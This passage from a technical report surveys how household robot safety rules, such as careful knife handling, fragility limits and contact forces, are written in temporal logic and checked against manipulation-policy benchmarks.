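| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | about 89% | 37.3% | 42% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled SmolVLA's violation rate across all rollouts. The rate in engaged rollouts fell somewhat, and the extra violations came from the robot touching things far more often. A household should care about the rate across all rollouts, because a broken glass matters just as much when the robot has been handling more objects. A developer who wants to know whether training improved the robot's handling needs the rate in engaged rollouts.

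Idle rollouts barely affect Fan and colleagues' results on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365. Leaving out rollouts without any contact changes a policy's safety rate by at most 3.8 percentage points in any suite.

### Violations per opportunity

Engagement is a coarse correction, since a robot that touches one cup and a robot that handles twelve both count as engaged. Huang and colleagues instead divide violations by triggered events. An event triggers a rule when it makes the "if" part of the rule true. For example, each time the robot lets go of an object, it triggers the rule that released objects must settle. If a policy releases 20 objects and two roll away, it scores 0.10 violations per triggered event. A policy that releases two objects, one of which rolls away, scores 0.50, although it caused fewer violations.

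The score isn't a probability, because one trigger can lead to several violations. A gripper that has touched raw food can then touch several clean things, and in the kitchen tasks the contamination rule had between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per trigger. A score pooled over all rules also mostly reflects the rules that trigger most often. In one comparison, rules about collisions and about starting an action safely accounted for 88% of all triggers.

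### Do more capable policies break fewer rules?

Huang and colleagues ran seven policies on LIBERO and five of them on RoboCasa-365, with 50 rollouts per task. On LIBERO, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per triggered event, with a correlation of −0.99. On RoboCasa-365, the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more capable policies are more dangerous. They conclude that greater capability does not go with greater safety on complex tasks.

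The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The kitchen correlation is based on five policies and isn't statistically significant. Five pairs of unrelated numbers would give a correlation at least this strong more than a fifth of the time. The LIBERO correlation is significant, but much of it may come from one policy, OpenVLA. OpenVLA had the worst collision record on LIBERO, and Fan and colleagues found that it succeeded in only 69% of rollouts there, while the four other policies that both groups tested on LIBERO all exceeded 93%.

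Fan and colleagues also tested the same five kitchen policies, on fewer tasks and with different rules. Their figures work out to a correlation of −0.55 between success and the share of unsafe rollouts. This correlation has the opposite sign from the previous one, and it isn't significant either.

Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing a single model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, after three training regimes that raised its success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%. Violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. With more training, the robot lost its grip less often but more often failed to get food or liquid into the intended container, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Fan and colleagues also found little difference in safety across five kitchen policies that started from the same positions. Success rose from 43% for the weakest policy to 82% for the strongest,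 while the share of safe rollouts stayed between 49% and 52%. Unsafe successes therefore rose from 20% to 38% of all rollouts.

So the kitchen evidence fits no clear relation between task success and safety better than a negative one. Within individual benchmark suites, Fan and colleagues found a weak positive link. When two policies are compared, the one that succeeds more often is also the safer one about two-thirds of the time.

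The link between task success and rule compliance is stronger across individual rollouts. In the same data, 58% of failed rollouts broke a clause, compared with 22% of successful ones. Huang and colleagues also found 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event in failed rollouts as in successful ones.

### Training on the monitor's verdicts

A monitor labels rollouts automatically, so its labels can also serve as training data. Fan and colleagues took π0.5, which already finished nearly every task in one LIBERO suite, and ran it eight times from each of 200 starting positions. Of its 1,577 successes, 202 were unsafe, almost always because the robot had pushed a bystander object. They paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting position, which gave 607 pairs, and used direct preference optimisation to train the policy to favour the safe run in each pair.

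On 200 new starting positions, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The three runs ended at 88.5%, 89.5% and 94.5% safe, so chance strongly affects the result. Imitating randomly chosen safe successes reached only 86.0%. Because the same clauses were used to label the training data and score the test, the result shows that a policy can learn to leave a neighbouring bowl alone, but not that it learned to avoid hazards that no clause covered.

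Peng and colleagues relied on imitation, and more demonstrations didn't always help. On their cabinet tasks, π0.5's rate of safe success stayed near zero when they increased the number of safe demonstrations per task from 8 to 40. They also trained versions of the policies with the safety rule written into the instruction. For π0.5, a plain-English rule raised the share of engaged rollouts without a violation from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks, but lowered it from 70% to 62% on stacking tasks.

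### What the rates depend on

The two sets of kitchen results show how much a violation rate depends on the rules used. For the same five policies, Fan and colleagues report that 47 to 59% of rollouts were unsafe, while Huang and colleagues report 29 to 42%. Task difficulty can't explain the gap, because the lower figures include multi-step tasks, on which policies break more rules. On short single-skill tasks, the only kind Fan and colleagues tested, Huang and colleagues found violations in 12% of rollouts. Changing the force limit also changes Fan and colleagues' unsafe share considerably. A statement such as "half of all runs are unsafe" therefore means little without the list of clauses and limits.

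All four groups' simulated results also rely on simulator state, which gives the monitor exact positions and contacts that no household robot can measure. Contact forces are the least reliable part of that state. Fan and colleagues warn that their physics engine smooths brief impacts, so the size of a force peak depends partly on the software. To check for false alarms, Huang and colleagues had a person review all 81 violations that the monitor flagged in the human demonstrations, and the reviewer confirmed every one. The reviewer looked at only 19 cases that the monitor had passed, which is too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

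These evaluations mostly leave out people. The scenes in the first study contain none, and the rules in the other two benchmarks concern objects, fixtures and food. A policy could therefore score perfectly on all three without being tested on how close it brings a knife to a child.

Two small experiments used real arms. Fan and colleagues used the SmolVLA policy to put sealed packages into a box with an SO-101, a low-cost arm. One of them labelled 40 rollouts from video, which was enough to check only two kinds of clause, those about bystander objects and those about slipping grasps. Of the 26 successful rollouts, 4 were unsafe because the package slipped or fell before its intended release, though it still ended up in the box.

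Peng and colleagues tested three fine-tuned policies on a real Franka arm and in roughly matched simulated scenes, with 30 rollouts in each setting for each of twelve combinations of policy, task and condition. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success, 0.88 for safe success and 0.09 for violations, so the simulated violation rates were almost no help in predicting how often the real robot would break a rule. An operator judged the real runs by eye, which may account for part of the mismatch.

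## How does "handle knives carefully" become a formula?

"Handle knives carefully" names no quantity, no moment and no person, so a monitor can't check it. Before writing any clause, an author has to ask what the care is meant to prevent. With a kitchen knife, the list of harms is fairly short:

- The blade can cut somebody who stands too close.
- The tip can stab somebody who walks into the arm.
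- A fast blade cuts deeper and leaves less time to step back.
- A person taking the knife can close a hand around the wrong end.
- A robot that goes off to wipe the table with the knife still in its gripper endangers people who aren't expecting a knife at all.

### From harms to clauses

Each harm needs an observable, meaning something the robot or simulator can measure that changes with the danger. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe this step for a home-care robot. They start from a principle, such as human autonomy, and choose a proxy for it, in this case whether the person agrees. They then tie the proxy to a capability of the robot, here voice recognition. If the robot lacks the capability, the developers have to add it or give up the function. By that standard, a robot that can't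 locate a person's hands shouldn't hand over knives, however good the formula is.

A first attempt at the knife rule has five clauses. The thresholds are invented, since choosing them is a separate problem.

- Distance: G (blade more than 0.30 m from every person)
- Blade angle: G (blade less than 30° from pointing straight down)
- Speed: G (tip slower than 0.25 m/s)
- Handover: G (handing over → handle points to within 30° of the receiver's hand)
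- Putting down: G (robot picks up knife → (no other task begins) W (knife in rack))

A resident who leans on the counter next to the knife rack violates the distance clause even when the robot is in another room. The first three clauses therefore need a condition, "whenever the knife is in the gripper", which makes them gated clauses. With this condition, a robot that drops the knife on the floor satisfies all three from the moment it lets go. The putting-down clause covers part of this case, since a knife on the floor isn't in the rack, but weak until allows the robot to stand next to the knife forever. A deadline for returning the knife would rule this out.

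### Cutting and handing over

These clauses suit a robot that is carrying a knife, but they don't allow it to use the knife. To chop a carrot, the robot holds the blade roughly level, about 90° from straight down, which exceeds the angle limit by about 60°. If it makes two smooth strokes a second and lifts the tip 5 cm each time, the tip reaches about 0.31 m/s, which is also over the speed limit.

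Handing over the knife violates different clauses. A knife handle is perhaps 12 cm long, so a hand gripping it is well within 0.30 m of the blade. The putting-down clause also fails, because the knife never reaches the rack and the robot may never start another task. That clause should end with "knife in rack or in the receiver's hand".

The quick repair is to write "unless cutting or handing over" after each clause, but then nothing restricts the knife at the moments when it is closest to people or moving fastest. Each exception should bring its own requirements:

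| | Carrying | Cutting | Handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from blade | Over 0.30 m from every person | Over 0.30 m from every person | Over 0.30 m, except from the receiver's hand and forearm |
| Blade angle from straight down | Under 30° | Free | Free |
| Tip speed | Under 0.25 m/s | Under 0.50 m/s | Under 0.05 m/s |
| Handle | Free | Free | Within 30° of the receiver's hand |

If N, C and H stand for everything in the three columns, from left to right, the formula is:

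G (knife in gripper → [(handing over → H) and (cutting and not handing over → C) and (neither → N)])

The putting-down clause is joined to this one with an "and". The words "cutting" and "handing over" need definitions as careful as the thresholds. Cutting could mean that the blade is within 10 cm of the chopping board. If handing over meant only that the robot holds the knife out towards somebody, a robot that thrust a knife at a person would qualify for the exception. A safer definition requires that the person has asked for the knife and is holding out a hand. For the same reason, the monitor shouldn't take either label from the robot's planner.

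### What "unless" means

The language for writing SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules includes exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the general form: "when" a condition holds, "then" an obligation applies, "unless" a second condition holds, "in which case" a different obligation applies. Further exceptions can follow.

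According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), earlier formalisations treated "unless" as an inclusive "or", which becomes ambiguous when a rule has two exceptions. "Keep 0.30 m away, unless cutting, unless handing over" could mean that at least one of the three must hold. It could also mean "(keep away or cutting) and (keep away or handing over)", which lets the blade come close only if the robot is cutting and handing over at the same time. The paper recommends an explicit if–then–else, which the knife formula uses. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost exception whose condition is true determines the response, and if that exception has no response attached, the rule doesn't apply.

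Exceptions also create conflicts between rules that look harmless on their own. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that helps a person with mild impairments cook pasta. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if the person is lying on the floor, but forbids it from calling for four minutes if the person doesn't agree. Suppose the person falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot must call by minute three but must not call before minute four. Cutting the ban to one minute resolves the conflict.

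A worse fault in the same rule was that the robot would leave an unconscious person on the floor, because it would treat their silence as refusal. The repaired ban applies only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to detect this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

The tool SLEEC-TK finds conflicts by comparing rules in pairs. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must still be able to do and a list of things it must never do. Someone writing a knife rule could run this second kind of check before any simulation. If the first list included "the robot can chop a carrot," the naive formula would fail the check. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that ordinary logic solvers can also handle this kind of reasoning.

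A solver can't determine which of two conflicting rules should take priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a case where one rule requires the robot to notify a caregiver and another blocks the message. The paper interprets this conflict as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the person's autonomy and privacy, which people have to settle.

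### Traffic law as a precedent

Road traffic offers the best evidence that vague rules can be made exact. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They studied the law, then wrote rules for dual carriageways in LTL and tested them on a public dataset. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys similar work on German law and the Vienna Convention, including rules on following distance and overtaking. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling traffic rules as automata with clocks and running them side by side to find conflicts.

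The most useful technique for specifying careful knife handling comes from a project described in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023). Researchers worked with a manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise 111 German rules for highway driving. They gave many vague terms two definitions, one sufficient and one necessary. A term certainly applies if a situation meets the sufficient definition, and certainly doesn't if the situation fails the necessary one. For the knife, 0.60 m of clearance might be enough to count as careful, and anything under 0.30 m might count as careless. Distances in between would be left undecided, so a small change from 0.31 m to 0.29 m wouldn't switch the monitor's verdict from careful to careless.

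The precedent applies only partly, because the law firm had a written code to interpret, while a household has a few remarks from residents, who may disagree.

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) is a method for certification, in which a regulator writes STL rules and checks a robot against them without seeing its software. In the paper, the researchers took the regulator's role and wrote the six rules themselves, three for a Mario Kart driver and three for a small wheeled robot. Retraining against the rules raised the share of runs that kept the car on the track from 8% to 99%. The paper reports an average gain of 43.8 percentage points, but this counts the sharp-turn rule as a gain of 53 points. The share of runs obeying that rule rose from 9% to 36%, a gain of 27 points, which brings the average down to 39.5.

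Several of the rules allow time for recovery. For example, a car that leaves the track must return within 60 time steps. The knife formula needs a similar window because the blade is level when it leaves the board at the end of a cut, and it can't turn to point down in a single step. Replacing the angle clause with "at some moment in the next two seconds, the angle is under 30°" allows time to turn, but a momentary dip satisfies it, as with the bouncing cup. ROVER's sharp-turn rule avoids this problem by requiring the gentler turning to last at least five steps. Sakano and colleagues list ambiguous translation by human regulators as a limitation of the method.

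### Switching a clause off

SafeVLA-Bench, the benchmark that adds STL clauses to LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, handles exceptions outside the formula. Fan and colleagues tag each task with the signals the simulator provides, what the task involves and what the objects are like. A clause applies if the task has every tag the clause needs and none that rules it out. Putting a wine bottle in the rack requires tilting it about 60°, but the tilt clause allows only 15°, so a tag turns the clause off for that task. The clause is also off for an empty bowl, which has nothing to spill. All 58 tasks share seven templates, with no exemptions for individual tasks, so nobody can drop a clause because it makes one result look bad.

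The drawback is that a removed clause stays off for the whole episode. In one LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. Turning the knob moves part of the scene, so the tags remove the clause about disturbing bystander objects. If the robot then shoves a neighbouring object while carrying the pot, the violation goes unnoticed, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The wine bottle has the same problem, because the robot can tilt it to any angle undetected on the way to the rack.

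A gate inside the clause is more precise. The tilt clause already applies only while the robot grips the object and has lifted it more than 5 cm. Adding "and the bottle is more than 15 cm from the rack" would keep the limit in force for most of the journey. Someone has to choose the 15 cm, and the monitor needs the rack's position, but this is little extra work to cover the robot's trip across the kitchen.

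*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps every safety clause active throughout the task. It turns an instruction into one STL formula, splits it into subtasks and copies every "always" clause into each of them. No safety clause lapses between phases, but if whoever writes the specification forgets to include the rack exception in the tilt clause, the robot can't rack the bottle.

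### When every success breaks a clause

Even with the tags, some tasks seem to require a violation, such as the drawer-to-counter task, in which no policy produced a clean success. Fan and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 tasks, every policy had some unsafe successes. The smallest share of unsafe successes for any policy was 57% for switching on a microwave, 77% for moving an object from the counter to a cabinet and 90% for a LIBERO knob-turning task.

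The task, the clause or the policies could be at fault. A single run that completes the task without a violation would prove that the task can be done safely, but the lack of such a run doesn't prove that it can't, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

The microwave is the easiest case to judge. The tags remove the clauses about bystanders and held objects, which leaves force, joint torque and self-collision. Torque never exceeded its limit and self-collisions were rare, so most of the violations must be contact forces above 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kg. Starting a microwave doesn't require that much force, so the violations are more likely to come from the policies or the simulator's contact model than from the task.

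The best test for the drawer would be to score a human operator or a motion planner on the same scene with the same clauses. If the operator or planner also violates a clause every time, the author should change the task or add an exception. Relaxing the clause before that test would let every policy pass and might hide a real fault.

### What no clause captures

An author could also try to learn the norm from people's behaviour. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) mined 17 "always" clauses from recordings of people steering robots along sidewalks. One clause requires a clearance of at least 0.6 m unless the crowd count is at least three, an exception that nobody wrote by hand. But the method assumes that every recorded run was acceptable, and it considers only the signals that the researchers chose, so someone would still have to think of measuring which way a knife handle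 points.

Suppose a robot carries a knife tip down at 0.20 m/s and passes 0.35 m behind a resident who hasn't noticed it. This satisfies every clause in the knife formula, yet most people would call it careless. A careful person would say "knife behind you" or wait. An author could add clauses for that, for wet floors, and for a child who tends to run into the kitchen, but the list has no natural end and each new clause can conflict with the others. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance.

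This is a good reason to leave the cases between the necessary and sufficient definitions to a person, or to a model that watches the video. Either reviewer can notice that the resident was startled, or that the robot used a knife on a bag it could have torn open. But two reviewers may disagree about the same run, and a person can't watch ten thousand runs. So the reviewer should be able to add violations to the monitor's list but not remove them. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass a run in which the blade was 10 cm from somebody's neck because the movement looked confident.

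## How can one formula cover every sharp, fragile or hot object?

The knife formula refers to a single knife, but a kitchen drawer may hold six, along with scissors, a peeler and a corkscrew. STL formulas refer to signals and LTLf formulas to propositions, and neither logic has variables that stand for objects. An author who wants a rule about "any fragile thing" therefore has to write one clause per object, generate the clauses with a program, or use a logic with object variables.

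### One clause per object

Suppose a counter holds a wine glass, a teapot and an egg, and the contact force on anything fragile must not exceed 20 N (an invented limit). In STL, the rule becomes:

G (20 − force on glass ≥ 0) and G (20 − force on teapot ≥ 0) and G (20 − force on egg ≥ 0)

If the forces peak at 5, 12 and 3 N, the margins are 15, 8 and 17 N, and the robustness is the smallest margin, 8 N.

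Rules about pairs grow faster. "Never put a hot thing next to a flammable one" needs 60 clauses for 4 hot objects and 15 flammable ones. If any of 40 objects could be either the hot one or the flammable one, it needs 1,560. In LTLf, the size of the automaton also depends on how the clauses are compiled. The rule "close the jar before lifting it" has an automaton with three states, so ten jars need 30 states if each jar has its own automaton. A single automaton for all ten needs 1,025 states because it has to track which jars the robot has already closed.

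The expansion also fixes the list of objects when the run starts. If a guest puts down a second wine glass at step 300, no clause covers it. If the first glass breaks and the simulator reports 0 N for it from then on, its clause is satisfied with a comfortable margin, but no clause covers the shards. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit for camera data. STL can handle a fixed number of objects by giving each one its own signals, but it can't handle an arbitrary number per frame.

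### "Always" inside or outside "for all"

First-order temporal logic adds variables and two quantifiers, "for all x" and "for some x", to the temporal operators. The author then has to decide which comes first:

- For all fragile x: G (force on x at most 20 N)
- G (for all fragile x: force on x at most 20 N)

The first version picks out the fragile objects once, at the start, and follows each of them. The second makes a new list at every step. They differ whenever the list changes:

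| Event | List made at the start | List made at every step |
|---|---|---|
| A guest puts down a wine glass at step 300 | The rule never applies to it | The rule applies from step 300 |
| The gripper hides the teapot from the camera | The rule still applies, but there may be no reading | The rule lapses until the camera sees the teapot again |
| The egg breaks at step 200 | The rule still refers to an egg that no longer exists | The egg drops off the list, but any earlier violation still counts |

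Goranko and Rumberg (2020), in *Supplement to Temporal Logic*, prove that the first version implies the second if the set of objects never changes. Suppose that everything will always obey the rule. At any later moment, it was true earlier that everything would obey the rule from then on, so everything obeys it at the later moment. This last step works only if every object present at the later moment was also present at the earlier one, and the guest's glass wasn't. The proof relies on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* calls "eternalist" quantification, which ranges over one unchanging set of objects. A "presentist" quantifier ranges only over what exists at the moment in question.

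The second version is better for most household hazards, since a robot shouldn't crush a glass just because the glass arrived late. But the robot's own gripper is likely to hide an object when the rule matters most, so the monitor should keep the object on the list for a while after the camera loses sight of it.

The order of G and "for some" also matters. "G (for some x: x is an adult in the kitchen)" lets two parents take turns watching the hob, while "For some x: G (x is an adult in the kitchen)" requires the same adult to stay the whole time.

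Metric first-order temporal logic adds time bounds, as in G (for all x: x released → F[0,2] x settled). To check this formula, the monitor must track each released object until it settles. A simulator preserves each object's identity, but a camera tracker may lose a rolling cup behind the kettle and give it a new number when it reappears. The monitor then reports a violation because no object with the old number is recorded as settling. *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, a 2013 paper, keeps such formulas checkable by letting quantifiers range only over things that appear in the trace. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) continues this line of work.

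Checking whether a set of quantified rules can be satisfied is much harder than monitoring one run. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) shows that the problem is ExpSpace-complete even with a single variable, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the formula. Capping the length of the trace makes the problem easier, but it is still impractical in the worst case. Someone checking for conflicts between rules is better off expanding the rules over the objects in a few typical kitchens and giving the result to an ordinary LTLf solver.

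### Quantifiers over what a camera sees

STQL, the logic for camera data that PerceMon monitors, has quantifiers over the objects in a frame. If the detector also supplies distances, an author could write "for all x in this frame, if x is a knife with confidence above 0.8, then x is more than 0.30 m from every person". This rule ignores a knife detected with a confidence of 0.79. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) defines a related logic that also works with three-dimensional shapes, which suit a kitchen better than boxes in an image.

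Checking a quantified formula is fast when the scene has few objects. Balakrishnan and colleagues timed two formulas in a driving simulator, each with two quantifiers. With two objects in view, a frame took about 7 microseconds to check. With ten, it took 0.54 milliseconds for one formula and 0.63 for the other, well within a control step of 50 milliseconds. However, going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by 39 for one formula and 27 for the other, so checking a full cutlery drawer, which holds far more than ten objects, could take much longer.

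One of those two formulas uses the wrong quantifier. It should require each object's box to overlap its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, it requires that for some object in the previous frame, *if* that object is the same one, the boxes overlap. Any other object satisfies this because the "if" part is false for it, so the formula is always true when the previous frame contains a second object. Replacing "for some" with "for all" fixes it. Similarly, "for some x: (x is a fire blanket → x is within reach)" is true in any kitchen that contains a spoon. With "for some", the two conditions should almost always be joined by "and" instead of the arrow used with "for all".

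### One wrong label can set the score

Robustness is the minimum over the objects for "for all", which works like a long "and", and the maximum for "for some", which works like a long "or". The score of the whole rule therefore comes from a single object.

On the counter with the glass, the teapot and the egg, the teapot had the smallest margin, 8 N, so the rule's score was 8 N. If the detector labels a plastic tumbler as glass and the robot presses it with 55 N while pulling it out of a stack, the tumbler's margin is −35 N. The rule's score then falls to −35 N, although nothing fragile was in danger. It is worse if the detector fails to label the egg as fragile. If the robot then squeezes the egg with 30 N, the true score is −10 N, but the monitor still reports 8 N.

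"For some" reverses these errors. If a rule requires a fire blanket within reach of the hob and the detector labels a tea towel as a fire blanket, the maximum comes from the towel and the monitor passes a kitchen that has no blanket. An extra label therefore causes a false alarm when the added object needs protection and a missed alarm when it provides protection.

A monitor should therefore report each object's name and margin along with the overall score. An engineer who sees "tumbler, −35 N" can quickly dismiss it, but without the name would have to replay the run to find out which object was involved.

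### Who decides what is fragile

In a simulator, the labels can come from a database. Huang and colleagues built one called ManipVerse for SafeManip, their benchmark of kitchen and tabletop rules. It covers 262 entities, including 220 object categories and 42 fixture classes, such as ovens and sinks. It has 60 properties and 1,569 links between entities and properties, about six per entity.

ManipVerse places each entity in four trees, which classify it by what it is (meat is a kind of food), its hazards (contamination), what can be done with it (microwavable), and its role in a task (movable object or heating fixture). Some labels come from the simulator's data, and others follow from fixed rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". A language model helped propose the rest, which the researchers checked against real settings.

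Each property describes one entity, and rules about pairs combine two properties. For example, one rule forbids running a heated fixture with something non-cookable inside. Nobody has to go through the 9,240 possible pairs of 42 fixture classes and 220 object categories by hand. The LTLf formulas in SafeManip contain no quantifiers, because the labelling program searches the scene and sets an ordinary proposition. For example, before the robot puts down a fragile object, the program checks whether more than two other objects stand within 1 cm of it at about the same height. If so, the action counts as unsafe.

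This keeps the formulas short, but a reader can't tell from them which objects they cover. It also makes omissions hard to spot. The database contains 1,569 of the 15,720 possible links, and if somebody forgot to mark the gravy boat as fragile, it would look the same as if they had decided the gravy boat wasn't fragile. The human check of SafeManip's alarms is unlikely to reveal a missing label, because a missing label raises no alarm.

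*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing household agents driven by language models, uses templates that name object categories, such as G not (‹sharp› on ‹sittable›). A program fills in the objects in the scene, so a knife and a sofa yield "never put the knife on the sofa". One expert labelled the objects and a second checked the labels.

Filling in a template for each object amounts to "for all", which isn't always what the author means. One printed rule requires that when the stove is on, a saucepan must be on it at the next step, and another requires the same of a coffee pot. In a kitchen with both, the robot must therefore put both on the stove. The hazard is presumably a burner with nothing on it, so the rule needs "for some x, x is cookware and x is on the stove".

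### Wildcards

SPECOLA, the tool for attaching STL monitors to simulators, offers a shorter notation. A user can select one entity, as in robot_0, or every entity of a class that has a given property, as in robot_contact_* followed by the property's name in brackets. Mensah and Kress-Gazit use the second form for their 140 N limit. The tool then monitors each contact between the robot and another body separately and names the contact that caused a violation. It adds entries for new contacts as they occur during a run, so the wildcard works like "for all" inside "always".

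The classes sort the simulator's entities into kinds such as robot, object and region. In LIBERO, objects also have roles such as "target" and "distractor". Neither the classes nor the roles indicate whether an object can break, so the same 140 N limit applies to a wine glass and a stove button. An author who wants a rule for fragile things has to supply the label in the adapter, the code that connects SPECOLA to a simulator. The label could come from ManipVerse, which has the categories that the wildcard lacks.

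A wildcard can also match less than its author expects. In the drawer task, a selector starting with region_* matches only the bottom drawer, because no other region has the property named in the brackets. Before a run, a SPECOLA command can list what each selector matches, and it is worth using in every new scene.

### Hot for ten minutes, sharp on one edge

A fixed label suits "liquid" better than "hot", because a pan stays hot only for a while after it leaves the hob. If a label made the pan permanently hot, the robot could never put it away in a drawer lined with paper. Zhan and colleagues separate the two in the rule G (hot(‹liquid›) → not drink(‹liquid›)), where "liquid" is a label from the database and "hot" is a state that can change during the run. If the simulator doesn't model temperature, the specification can use a timer instead and treat a pan as hot for ten minutes after it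 leaves a lit burner.

Contamination also begins partway through a run, and in SafeManip it spreads. If raw meat touches a chopping board for more than 20 consecutive frames (one second), the board becomes contaminated, and a plate that then rests on the same part of the board for that long becomes contaminated too. Such chains have no length limit, so a first-order formula can't follow them and a program has to track them instead. The simulator has no way of washing anything, so anything contaminated, including the gripper, stays contaminated until the end of the run.

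Huang and colleagues store contamination as spots on a surface, which move with the object, so touching the clean end of the board doesn't spread contamination. The same approach would work for a knife, which is sharp along one edge and at the tip but safe to hold by the handle. A rule that treats the whole knife as sharp would forbid the robot from picking it up.

Whether an object is fragile depends on what happens to it. A wine glass survives a firm grip but breaks if it knocks against the tap, and an egg breaks either way. A specification writer can replace the yes-or-no label with a force limit for each object and write G (for all x: force on x at most limit(x)), with a separate limit for impacts. A wrong entry in the database then shifts the margin instead of turning the rule off for that object. If the egg's limit should be 20 N but the database has 25 N, a 30 N squeeze still violates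 the rule.

### Labels from a vision model

The robot has to estimate the properties of the objects it sees, because no database lists the contents of a real kitchen. *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose materials for each object, then estimates properties such as hardness and friction at each point of its surface. These estimates could distinguish a blade from its handle. *PUGS* (2025) uses GPT-4 to predict properties from a single image and maps them onto a three-dimensional model of the object.

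An object's appearance doesn't reveal all its physical properties. According to *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (2025), vision-based methods often miss hardness, elasticity and roughness, so the paper adds touch. *ViTacPhys* (2026) also combines vision and touch. On new objects from familiar categories, it is right 87.5% of the time about mass and 97.5% of the time about friction, and its stiffness estimates are off by 9% on average. These figures aren't for hazard labels. The estimates also depend on handling the object, so they aren't available to a robot that needs to know whether something is fragile before it closes its gripper. Heat is even harder to detect, because a hot pan looks just like a cold one to an ordinary camera.

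Using the mass figure for scale, suppose a model labels fragility correctly 87.5% of the time, with independent errors. It would label all 20 objects on a counter correctly only 7% of the time. At 97.5% accuracy, that rises to 60%. Because a "for all" rule takes its score from the worst object, one wrong label can make the verdict wrong.

If 5 of the 20 objects are fragile, the 87.5% model misses 0.6 of them on average, and the robot can crush those without raising an alarm. The model also labels an average of 1.9 sturdy objects as fragile, so about 30% of its fragile labels are wrong, and the robot may set off a false alarm whenever it grips a mislabelled object firmly. These false alarms would also mislead a search for failures, because pressing on a mislabelled tumbler easily produces a negative score.

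Missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm, because it can leave broken glass on the floor, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. When the model's label is uncertain, the monitor should therefore treat the object as fragile, sharp or hot, and not as a fire blanket. Reviewers will have more alarms to dismiss, but they can correct a label once and apply it to every recorded run.

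## How are contact events and force limits written down?

Before writing a force limit, such as 20 N for an egg, the specification writer has to decide which contacts it applies to, when a contact begins and how long a force must last to matter. Many contacts occur at once in a kitchen: the robot's fingers touch the egg, the egg touches its carton, the robot's forearm leans on the counter, and a pan sits untouched on the hob.

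### From a contact list to an event

At each step, a simulator can list the pairs of bodies that touch and the force between them. In Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench format, one entry records 12.4 N between a link of the arm and the table. A separate list labels each body as robot, target, bystander or furniture. A clause about the arm hitting furniture then applies only to entries that pair a robot body with a furniture body. The benchmark filters out contacts that exist from the start, such as a plate resting on the table.

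Two bodies often touch at several points. If a heavy pot presses on a shelf at four points with 60 N each, the largest force is 60 N and the total is 240 N, so the pot violates a 200 N limit only if the monitor uses the total. SPECOLA uses the resultant force for each pair of bodies, while Fan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the contacts they select. Adding forces across pairs can hide a squeeze. If two fingers press on a glass from opposite sides with 15 N each, their forces nearly cancel.

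"Touching" can be a predicate such as force − 1 ≥ 0, where 1 N is a detection threshold chosen for illustration. "Contact begins" is a rising edge, meaning the bodies touch now but did not touch one step ago. In SPECOLA's backward-looking notation, this is "touching and not F[1,1] touching", because F[1,1] refers only to the previous step.

The force often crosses the threshold repeatedly while two bodies settle against each other, which engineers call chatter. The table shows an invented example and two ways to smooth it.

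| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (N) | 0 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Touching | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Touching now and one step ago | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Touching now or one step ago | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The plain predicate has rising edges at steps 2 and 4, so it counts one touch as two. Requiring the contact to persist ("now and one step ago") gives a single event, but three steps late, and would miss a touch that lasted only one step. Bridging the gap ("now or one step ago") gives a single event that starts on time. Persistence suits a contact that the rule requires, such as a shelf under a mug, while bridging suits a contact that the rule forbids, because it never discards a touch. Huang and colleagues add short persistence, grace and timeout windows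 to some of their predicates to suppress momentary simulator noise.

A rising edge gives almost no information about the severity of a contact. If the force jumps from 0 to 200 N, the robustness of "contact begins" is the smaller of 199 N and 1 N, which is 1 N. A jump from 0 to 3 N also gives 1 N. Edges are therefore useful for timing other requirements, but measuring severity requires a separate force clause.

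### Writing the rules

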